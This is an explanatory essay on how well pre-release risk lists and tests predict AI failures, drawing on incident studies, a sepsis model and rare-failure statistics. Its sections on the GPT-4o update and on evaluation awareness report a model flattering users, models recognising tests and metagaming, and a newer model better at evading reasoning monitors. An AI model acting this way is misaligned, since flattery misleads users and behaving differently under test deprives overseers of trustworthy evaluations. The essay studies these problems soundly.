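Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups have a blind spot for malicious use, such as scams that use faked videos. They may well be right that developers give it too little thought, but the percentages measure how much attention each risk gets, not whether anyone foresaw it. Malicious use accounts for 4% of the developers' 37,401 mentions, or about 1,500, so plenty of cards did name it. The shares also have to add up to 100%, so a developer who adds three sentences about bias lowers the share for malicious use without having forgotten it.

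The developers' list also draws on fewer distinct accounts of risk than the number of cards suggests. Of 64,116 cards with a section on risk, 52,983 still contained the template's request to fill it in. Many of the rest were copies of one another, perhaps often because somebody had adapted an existing model and kept its card, and the researchers counted every copy. They also compared the categories as a whole and didn't check whether a particular model's card had named the risks that later came true for that model. The study is good evidence that most people who publish models write little or nothing about risk, but it can't show what share of failures a serious attempt would have predicted.

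Published lists of harms look much more complete when researchers try to fit incidents into them. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) sorted 499 incidents involving generative AI into 41 types of harm, 40 of which earlier work had already named. The exception was AI output flooding places meant for human work. For example, magazines closed their online submissions because they were receiving so many machine-written stories.

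Li and colleagues reached their score of 40 out of 41 by starting with categories from existing lists and looking for the best fit, which makes a new category less likely, so the score does not measure how well the lists forecast failures. Some of those lists also drew on earlier incidents, possibly including some that Li and colleagues studied. The categories are also broad. "Impersonation/identity theft" covers both a fake video of a finance director and a cloned voice asking a grandmother for money, and a bank would need different defences against each.

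Still, the study suggests that some people had foreseen malicious use. Malicious use contributed to 198 of the 499 incidents, more than any other cause, and the literature had already described the resulting harms. The researchers attributed only six incidents to a plausible use that developers had failed to anticipate, although news reports seldom include what developers anticipated.

### Company filings and 1,901 incidents

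The closest thing to a large-scale test for AI uses companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Registered companies must describe the risks that matter to investors, and each filing is dated, so anyone can check what a company had written before something went wrong. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents with filings by the companies that supplied or used the systems. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings in the filings into 24 risk types, and agreed closely with a human on samples of each.

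In 852 cases (45%), the company had disclosed the risk type before the incident. In another 99 (5%), it disclosed it only afterwards, and in 950 (50%), it never did. Only a disclosure made before the incident can count as a forecast, so 45% is the figure to compare with the hospitals'.

Disclosure rates varied widely by type of harm. Companies had disclosed the risk type in advance for 62% of system failures, in which the AI breaks down, makes errors or comes under attack, or 67% if later disclosures count. For "social system harms", which include damage to public information, democracy and the distribution of power, the figures were 1% and 2%. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of failure that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent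 Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of harm in any filing before or after.

The 950 undisclosed cases are a poor measure of what companies failed to foresee. A company has to disclose a risk only if a reasonable investor would consider it important, so its staff can foresee a harm to other people and lawfully leave it out. Someone at Google, for example, had very likely realised that search rankings affect publishers. Amazon had disclosed the risk type for only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident may be too small to matter to investors in companies so large.

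A disclosure may not show much foresight either. At the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, 13% of the companies disclosed some AI harm. By the third quarter of 2026, 57% did. Companies rarely added a risk type because of their own incidents. Only 6% of new disclosures followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Many companies probably added warnings about AI because investors and lawyers had started to expect them. The share of incidents whose risk type the company never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but this doesn't mean that companies had become much better at predicting failures.

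According to earlier research that Allmendinger and colleagues cite, companies that disclosed cybersecurity risks used to be more likely to suffer a breach later, so the disclosures were informative. That link weakened after the commission's 2011 guidance led companies to disclose these risks regardless of their exposure. If every company lists every risk, the lists are complete but don't show which companies are most at risk.

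The incidents are also an unrepresentative sample. Five companies account for 76% of them. The study leaves out OpenAI, which does not file with the commission, although the databases link it to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Malicious use and related misconduct make up 43% of all the incidents in the databases but only 8% of those in the comparison, largely because reports of scams often don't identify whose AI the scammer used. The study is therefore weakest on this category, which Rao and colleagues thought people neglected most.

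### How wide categories raise the score

Broad entries, such as "sends money it should not send", inflate coverage, and Allmendinger and colleagues measured by how much. They repeated their comparison with seven broad domains in place of the 24 risk types, and then counted a company as having disclosed the risk if it had mentioned any AI harm at all. The first column of figures follows from their published counts:

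| What counts as a match | Disclosed before the incident | Never disclosed | Social system harms never disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of 24 risk types | 45% | 50% | 98% |
| The same one of 7 domains | 53% | 42% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 71% | 26% | 33% |

With seven domains, a warning that a chatbot may give wrong answers counts as a warning of damage to public information, since both are forms of misinformation. This is why so many social system harms appear to become foreseen in the second row, although the companies' disclosures are the same. The last row shows that in about a quarter of cases the company disclosed no AI harm of any kind, so at least that share would count as unforeseen under any choice of categories.

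Even matching by 24 risk types overstates how well companies' warnings described later incidents. Two language models each compared the incident with the earlier warning in 94 cases where a company had disclosed the risk type both before and after the incident. One model classified 46 warnings as describing the harm for the same kind of system or use, 43 as describing it only in general terms, and five as not describing it at all. One of the general warnings was Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed", which counted as advance disclosure that its Bing chatbot would make things up in long conversations. Tesla made 26 of the 46 specific warnings, mostly about crashes.

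If only specific warnings counted, the share of incidents that companies had disclosed in advance would fall from 45% to roughly 22%. For the same filings and incidents, the share can be about 22% or 71%, depending on how closely a warning has to match the incident.

The medical studies have the same problem on a smaller scale. The British cancer centre's list included a planner producing a treatment plan that the machine could not deliver. The technical fault that the manufacturer called unpredictable also resulted in an undeliverable plan, but Gilmore and Rowbottom counted it as a miss, presumably because the cause was different. If a failure mode is defined without its cause, the list did include this one, and its score rises from 25 to 26 out of 38. Gilmore and Rowbottom also note that published lists for radiosurgery, a related treatment, range from 86 to 409 failure modes. The longest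 took 258 hours of work, and its coverage would not be directly comparable to that of a list of 36.

A single coverage figure is therefore of little use without some of the entries it is based on. It is more useful to ask whether anyone could have acted on each entry. A ward with "omitted dose" on its list could have nurses check the drug charts for gaps at the end of each shift. The entry "AI algorithms may be flawed" was too general for anyone at Microsoft to do much with.

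### Failures that people named and did not prevent

Coverage counts a failure as predicted if it was on the list, even if it then happens hundreds of times. Taylor's distinction between accidents that analysts predicted and accidents that they did not is more useful, because the two call for different remedies. The plants in the first group had already listed the failure and needed managers who would act on that entry, so a longer list would not have saved anyone.

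Tesla is the clearest example among the AI companies of having the kinds of incidents it had warned about. It had disclosed the risk type for 93% of its incidents, the highest share among the eight companies with the most disclosed incidents. Companies use securities filings to warn investors, not to plan prevention, so this record is less damning than it sounds. But companies seldom made specific changes even to the warnings. Where they had disclosed a risk type both before and after an incident, they left the passage unchanged in 45% of cases and made only unspecific changes in another 44%.

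Much of the harm from malicious use also seems to belong in this group. Researchers had described faked videos and automated fraud, but both continued because they are profitable and hard to stop. Most of the incidents that Li and colleagues studied harmed people who were not using the AI system. A developer whose customers are safe has less reason to spend money on prevention, even if its list of failures is complete.

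Failures that nobody named are a separate problem, and the studies suggest some easy ways to reduce it. A second analyst using another method would have added 11 hazards to the car's FMEA. The hospital teams would have found the omitted doses if they had begun by reading their own incident reports. Asking for comments can also help. Shebl and colleagues sent the antibiotic lists to 56 colleagues, and although only three replied, one of them noticed that the teams had left out checking for allergies. Taylor recommends comparing each analysis with a large collection of past accidents, which should help when a hazard is rare at any one plant but has occurred elsewhere. These methods help little with a kind of failure that has never happened anywhere.

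## Whether tests before release match use after it

Once a company has identified a failure mode, it usually runs a test to estimate how often the failure will occur. That works only if the test resembles real use, and it may not. Customers may send inputs that the test didn't include. Two models with the same test score may behave differently elsewhere. The company may have measured the wrong thing, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

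### When the inputs change

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs on which people trained or tested a system and those it meets in use. It can raise a failure rate even though the model stays exactly the same. Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot invents a returns policy in 50 of every 100,000 ordinary conversations, but in 1,050 of every 100,000 conversations about presents, because its instructions barely mention them. If presents come up in 4% of conversations, the overall rate per 100,000 is

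0.96 × 50 + 0.04 × 1,050 = 90

After Christmas the share rises to 20%, and the rate becomes

0.80 × 50 + 0.20 × 1,050 = 250

The shop could have predicted this if it had measured the two rates separately and known how many people would ask about presents. But both rates would be out of date if the correct answers also changed. For example, if the shop extended its returns period in January, some replies that were right in the test would be wrong.

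A well-known example is a model for predicting sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Epic Systems, whose software holds the patient records of many American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals used it. It recalculated each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

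*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) then tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported an AUC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined success rather than from distribution shift. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had relied on billing records to decide who had sepsis and had dated the onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well by that standard by picking up signs that doctors have already noticed, which does little to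 help them. The Michigan team used a different definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had stepped in. Singh thought Epic had answered a less useful question, not that it had made a mistake in its analysis.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison of nine hospitals in one network that provides better evidence of distribution shift. The same model had an AUC of 0.54 at one hospital and 0.72 at another. One team did all the measuring, so a change of definition is unlikely to explain the difference. The model did worst at the two hospitals where sepsis was most common (about 12% of stays) and tied for best at the one where it was rarest (4%). The average AUC across all the outside tests in the review was 0.65.

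The inputs can also change suddenly at a single hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case of COVID-19. The number of patients fell by 35%, but alerts rose by 43%, and the share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after nurses complained. Hospitals had cancelled routine surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average and some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but the study did not measure accuracy. Whether or not they were correct, a hospital that had planned its staffing around the old alert rate would have expected too few alerts.

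Epic released a second version in 2022 that hospitals can train on their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had done this local training. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. Epic had reported 0.83 to 0.86, so its forecast was about right this time. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. Epic had also changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from local training.

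The new version still needs checking at each site. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied another's threshold could easily miss far more sepsis cases than it expected. Only 13% to 26% of the patients flagged at these thresholds had sepsis, so false alarms also remain common. As of August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations used the new version, but more than 100 still used the old one.

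Even at one site, the score depends on what the testers count as sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the second version silently for almost six months at a group of hospitals in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they compared its predictions with. A hospital that saw only the highest figure would expect too much if its doctors used one of the other definitions.

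### Models that tie on the test

Training a model usually starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. If developers train the same design on the same data with ten different seeds, they get ten different models, often with nearly identical test scores.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new examples from the same source as the training data. A test on such examples gives no basis for choosing between these models, so the developer ends up with an arbitrary one. D'Amour and colleagues found that the models often behave differently in use, so it matters which one the developer gets.

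Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, infected people pass on the disease at a rate β and stay infectious for D days on average. Early on, when nearly everyone can still catch it, the number of cases grows at the rate

β − 1/D

and early data reveal nothing else about the two numbers. Suppose cases grow at a rate of 0.2 a day. That fits a disease with β = 0.6 that lasts 2.5 days, and it fits one with β = 0.25 that lasts 20 days equally well. In the first case, about 6% of the population is infected at the peak. In the second, the figure is about 48%. A learning program given only the early data will pick one of these, or something in between, depending on where it happened to start.

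Underspecification differs from the usual explanation of why models fail in new conditions. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious spots. The ink does help predict cancer in such photographs, so any model trained on them will tend to use it, and all of these models should do badly on photographs without ink. When the training process is underspecified, by contrast, only some models fail in the new conditions, and the developer can't tell from the usual test which kind they have.

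To find out how common this is, the researchers trained batches of models that differed only in the random seed or some equally minor choice, then gave them harder tests. One batch of 50 image classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so one model might get 24% right and another 15%. A model's score on the ordinary photographs did little to predict its score on the pixelated ones. The effect depended on the type of change, and the models differed much less on photographs that were just too bright.

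The medical results are similar but weaker. The researchers trained ten models to detect eye disease in people with diabetes, using images from several types of camera. The models' performance varied more on a test of 287 images from a type of camera not used in training. The performance of ten models for skin conditions also varied on some skin types, but chance could explain the variation on most types.

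Language models with similar test scores can differ in how much they rely on stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT five times from scratch, then adapted each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences were in meaning. All 100 resulting models agreed well with human ratings, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.90. The researchers then measured how much closer each model rated sentences about various jobs to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking." The correlation between this difference and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. An employer that chose a model for its accuracy would not have known how strongly it relied on these stereotypes.

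These models are all old and small by 2026 standards, but people have found the same pattern since. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser six times, with a different random seed each time. On recordings like those in the training data, the best and worst versions differed by 0.04 percentage points in the share of words they got wrong. On a more varied set of recordings, they differed by 8.57 points, and the version that had done best on the first set did worst.

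Ginjala and colleagues also point out that when people report a margin of error from testing one version of a system, it allows for chance in choosing the recordings but not for chance in training. For Black speakers, whom the system served worst, that margin was 1.76 points wide, while the error rate varied by 4.68 points from seed to seed. When the researchers roughly doubled the training data and included harder recordings, the seed had a larger effect than a design change they were studying in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23.

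Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small models on facts about the positions of cities. The models' training scores were all within 5% of each other. The researchers then taught each model to work out angles between cities, using only groups of cities that were all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On groups that mixed the two, the models' accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%. Of the 27 models with the best original training scores, two generalised well, about as many as one would expect from picking 27 at random.

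Large language models may have less of this problem. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models trained with different seeds became more alike late in training, whereas smaller ones never did. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared fifty training runs and found that performance on standard tasks was largely stable. But one would expect even underspecified models to agree on standard tasks and ordinary text. Forecasters worry about rare cases, and Fehlauer and colleagues also found that the models agreed less about rare words than common ones.

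A company that can test the finished model avoids part of the problem, because it doesn't need to know how models trained from other seeds would have behaved. But if the shoe shop's supplier later retrains the model, the shop's old forecast may no longer hold, even if the supplier reports that the benchmark scores have not changed. The studies above suggest that the shop should run its own tests again, especially on unusual conversations.

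### An update that users liked

Testing with real users and realistic conversations does not help if the company measures the wrong thing. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 28 April, OpenAI was withdrawing it.

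OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed this problem. After a model's initial training, OpenAI has it write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. The update also changed other things, such as how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The user feedback probably made the shift toward sycophancy worse.

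OpenAI's offline evaluations gave generally good results before the release. These are fixed sets of test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. None of the evaluations it used for release decisions measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, rather than ordinary users whom the model might flatter.

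OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. It looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. The users who got the new model seemed to like it.

The only warning came from some of the expert testers, OpenAI staff who talk to each new model to get a sense of how it behaves. They said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the good numbers than to this vague unease and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

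The A/B test was the most realistic of these checks because it put the real product in front of real people. But it was in a way the most misleading, because it measured whether they liked the answers, and people often like flattery. Testing with more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. The test was also a poor check on the training because both used the same kind of feedback. The shoe shop could make this mistake by judging its chatbot on customer satisfaction, since a customer who gets a refund for two-year-old shoes will probably give it five stars.

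OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Any measure of coverage would have counted this failure as foreseen, but OpenAI had no test for it that could stop a release.

After releasing the update, OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend and by Sunday concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. People who favour learning about failures after release can fairly cite this as a success for monitoring, though for several days the model had been giving bad advice to people who may have relied on it.

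OpenAI then said that behaviour problems, including unreliability, deception and personality issues, could now block a release even when the A/B test looked good and the evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned trials with volunteers who would give direct feedback, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

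The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting the automated tests and A/B tests overrule the experts. This is easier to see in hindsight. OpenAI does not say how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, so it's hard to know how much weight their unease deserves. But it is at least a good reason to look further before a release. In this case, someone could have spent an afternoon asking the model to comment on bad business plans.

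OpenAI also noticed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. This distribution shift made the model's flattery more harmful. Flattery about a poem does little damage, but someone who has decided to stop taking their medication needs an honest answer.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will make it look safer than it is. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

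- **Detection.** They gave a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 the full record of a conversation or task and asked whether it came from a test or from real use.
- **Stated awareness.** A monitor read the model's chain of thought and looked for places where it said that someone was testing its alignment, roughly whether it would behave as its makers intend.
- **Metagaming.** Another monitor looked for reasoning about the oversight process, such as how someone might check or grade the answer.

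They compared traditional tests with real ChatGPT conversations:

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled a test by the detector | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Stated awareness (alignment tests only) | 1.2–26.8% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

The ranges are wide because the researchers used several kinds of test, from mathematics competitions to scenarios meant to tempt a model into scheming. The detector seemed to rely mainly on obvious clues, such as an exam-style question or an instruction to write the answer to a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. When the researchers replayed real conversations instead, as in deployment simulation, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

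The detection figure of nearly 100% shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise a test when someone asks it directly and shows it the whole record, but not that it recognised the test while taking it. Stated awareness, which was much less common, is a closer measure of that. The stated rate may be too low, though, because a model could recognise a test without writing anything about it.

A model can recognise a test without behaving differently in it. In a mathematics test, recognition doesn't help the model solve problems it otherwise couldn't, although it could deliberately do badly. Tests of honesty or restraint are more likely to mislead, because a model can behave well during the test even if it usually doesn't.

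Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot invents policies in 90 of every 100,000 conversations it classifies as real, but never in those it classifies as tests. If it recognises tests, and mistakes real conversations for tests, as often as GPT-5.2's detector did, it would invent about one policy in a test of 100,000 conversations and about 85 in the same number of real ones. A forecast based on the test would be too low by a factor of more than 80, and a bigger test would not fix it. If the chatbot recognised tests just as often but behaved the same in them, the forecast would be right.

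There is some evidence that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. Williams and colleagues used a model to classify whether each instance of awareness or metagaming had influenced the decision, and it found influence more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations. But this is one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, and that reasoning may not describe what caused the decision. A more direct method is to run the same task twice, once with clues that it is a test and once without, and compare the results. The shop could do this by replacing a customer called "Test User" with order number 12345 with one who has a normal name and order number.

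Developers can also discard the results in which the model mentions being tested, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra's replayed coding tasks. This works only if the model's reasoning shows when it has recognised a test.

The assumption that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use is becoming less safe. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports that the model showed more signs of recognising that it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. The two models may behave equally well in real use, or the newer one may behave worse but be better at recognising tests, and the scores alone can't show which is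 true.

### Equal scores and unequal work

A test can also mislead about how useful a model will be, even if the model behaves no differently when tested. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 score about the same. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. None of the six fully met the standard on any task.

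Benchmark questions tend to have answers that a computer can check, whereas much of Epoch's work requires deciding what is worth saying. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a risk for companies that use one model to grade another, since the grader may make the same mistake.

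The result shows that two models with the same index score can differ a lot at a particular job, so the shoe shop should not expect a benchmark index to predict which model will handle refunds better. It doesn't establish which model is better at work in general, because the tasks came from one employer, and Epoch's staff chose them and set the standard. Another organisation might find a smaller gap, or find that the other model does better.

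### Predicting success from a profile of abilities

Some researchers think tests could predict much more if they produced something more informative than an average. Two models may have the same average score because one is better at reasoning and the other knows more facts. An employer can learn little from those scores about which model suits a job that needs only one of these strengths.

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, describe a way to separate such abilities. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as reasoning and different kinds of knowledge, and a language model rates each test question on every scale. The researchers then estimate the ability of the model being tested on each scale from how its success falls as the demands rise. To predict whether it will succeed at a new task,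 they rate that task on the same scales.

A simplified version with a single scale shows the idea. If a model's ability is θ and a task's demand is d, the probability of success could be

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where a determines how sharply success falls as tasks get harder. With θ = 3 and a = 1.5, the model would succeed 82% of the time on tasks at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 18% at level 4. The shop could rate a few hundred customer questions, find that most are at level 2 but those about customs duties are at level 4, and send the latter to an employee. It would not need to have tested the model on customs duties.

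The researchers tested the method on 15 language models and 63 tasks. It predicted success on individual questions better than systems that worked directly from the questions' wording, and its advantage was greatest for tasks and benchmarks that had not been used to build the predictor. This is encouraging because ordinary benchmark scores are least helpful for new tasks. If a job changes, the employer can rate its new demands and recalculate the prediction.

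To forecast failures, the method needs tasks where someone can judge whether the answer was right, which is harder for the kind of work Epoch tested. Its scales must also cover whatever makes a task difficult. If the chatbot gives in to customers who complain three times, and no scale reflects persistence, two conversations could have identical ratings and very different results. The language model that rates the questions can also make mistakes.

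The method also predicts what a model can do, but many failures come from what it tends to do. GPT-4o was able to tell someone that a plan was bad, but the update made it less inclined to, and a profile of its abilities might have looked the same before and after. A profile could help the shoe shop choose between two models or decide which questions need an employee. To measure how often the chosen model gives in to persistent customers, the shop would still have to test it with such customers or good imitations of them.

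## How far rare failures can be estimated from tests

A test that matches real use perfectly can still miss a failure if it is too short. The shoe shop's chatbot gives away a customer's address about once in 100,000 conversations. If the shop runs 10,000 realistic trial conversations before launch, there is a 90% chance that it will see no leak.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose each conversation has the same probability p of containing a leak, whatever happens in the others. The chance that n conversations contain no leak at all is

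(1 − p)^n

Statisticians usually look for the value of p that would make such a clean test happen only 5% of the time, and treat higher values as implausible. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n test conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result often called the rule of three. After 10,000 conversations without a leak, the bound is 3 in 10,000, or 30 per 100,000, which is 30 times the true rate of 1 per 100,000. To lower the bound to 1 per 100,000, the shop would need 300,000 conversations without a leak, or three months of its normal traffic.

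The shop would also need luck, because a chatbot that leaks exactly once in 100,000 conversations has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 without a leak. To have a 90% chance of passing, its leak rate would have to be about 28 times lower than the shop requires. If one leak occurs, the upper bound on the leak rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of conversations tested, so the shop would need about 470,000 conversations to reach the same assurance.

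The rule assumes that no failure goes unnoticed. If the shop's grader misses half the leaks, the bound doubles to 6/n. The rule also assumes that the conversations are independent. Ten thousand conversations with the same 100 customers provide less evidence than 10,000 with different people, because a customer who didn't trigger a leak in one conversation is less likely than a new customer to trigger one in the next.

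The problem is worse for a company with a very large number of users. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

chance of appearing at all in a simulation of 1 million. If people then have 100 million real conversations with the product, the company should expect the failure ten times. A clean simulation would not have ruled out 300 times, since the bound from 1 million conversations is 3 per million.

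OpenAI's deployment simulation study had a similar limit. Williams and colleagues forecast only that no new failure mode would occur in at least 0.003% of GPT-5.4's ChatGPT replies, which is the same bound that a sample of 100,000 replies with no failures would give. A failure mode just under that threshold would still occur almost 3,000 times in 100 million replies.

In 2016 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, did the same arithmetic for driverless cars. Human driving in the United States led to about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. If the developer changed the software during that time, it would have to justify counting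 the miles driven with the old version.

### The classic limits on testing software

Engineers reached this conclusion about ordinary software much earlier. The best-known target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why this target is reasonable. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

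Testing software for long enough to show that it meets the target can be impractical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years, before failing. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once should still expect to wait 114 years for the first failure, and Butler and Finelli thought that a project could rarely afford more than ten copies.

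One shortcut is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on each input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extended that trend and found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the airliner standard. The 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the experiment's five other programs, the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. These estimates all depend on the trend continuing far beyond the data.

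Littlewood and Strigini observed the same diminishing returns in tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated average time to the next failure grew by a factor of 3.6, but the total testing time grew by a factor of almost 12. Their explanation is that the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so engineers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less.

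Data on large systems support this explanation. In 1984, Adams, a researcher at IBM, published a study of how often individual software faults caused trouble for customers. In the data that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of running. A single customer would almost certainly never encounter any given one of these faults, but a supplier with 5,000 customers would hear about it roughly once a year. Repairing a fault can also add a new one, which may be worse.

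Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple rule for what to expect after a period without failures. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a system will run for a further time t without failing, after running for a time t₀ without failing, is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. If the shop counts conversations instead of hours, 10,000 without a leak give it only a 9% chance of getting through its first month of 100,000 conversations without one.

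The shop may already have reasons to think leaks are rare. It can include those reasons in the calculation, but then most of its confidence comes from them and little from the test. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an engineer who needs a system to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. The engineer would essentially have to believe the system was that reliable before testing it.

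A good track record is one possible reason for such a belief. If a developer's last n products all met a safety target, and the observer again starts with no opinion, the chance that the next one will meet it is

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

After eight good releases in a row, the formula would give a 90% chance that the ninth is also good. That is some comfort, but most people would want a much higher chance before trusting the ninth model with something dangerous. The formula also assumes that the ninth model resembles the other eight, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

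Testers can also estimate a very low failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of separate parts of a system, but only if those parts fail independently. If a chatbot leaks an address in 1 conversation in 1,000, and a separate monitor misses 1 leak in 1,000, multiplying gives one undetected leak per million conversations. But experiments with programs written by separate teams found that the programs tended to fail on the same inputs, partly because some inputs are harder than others for every team.

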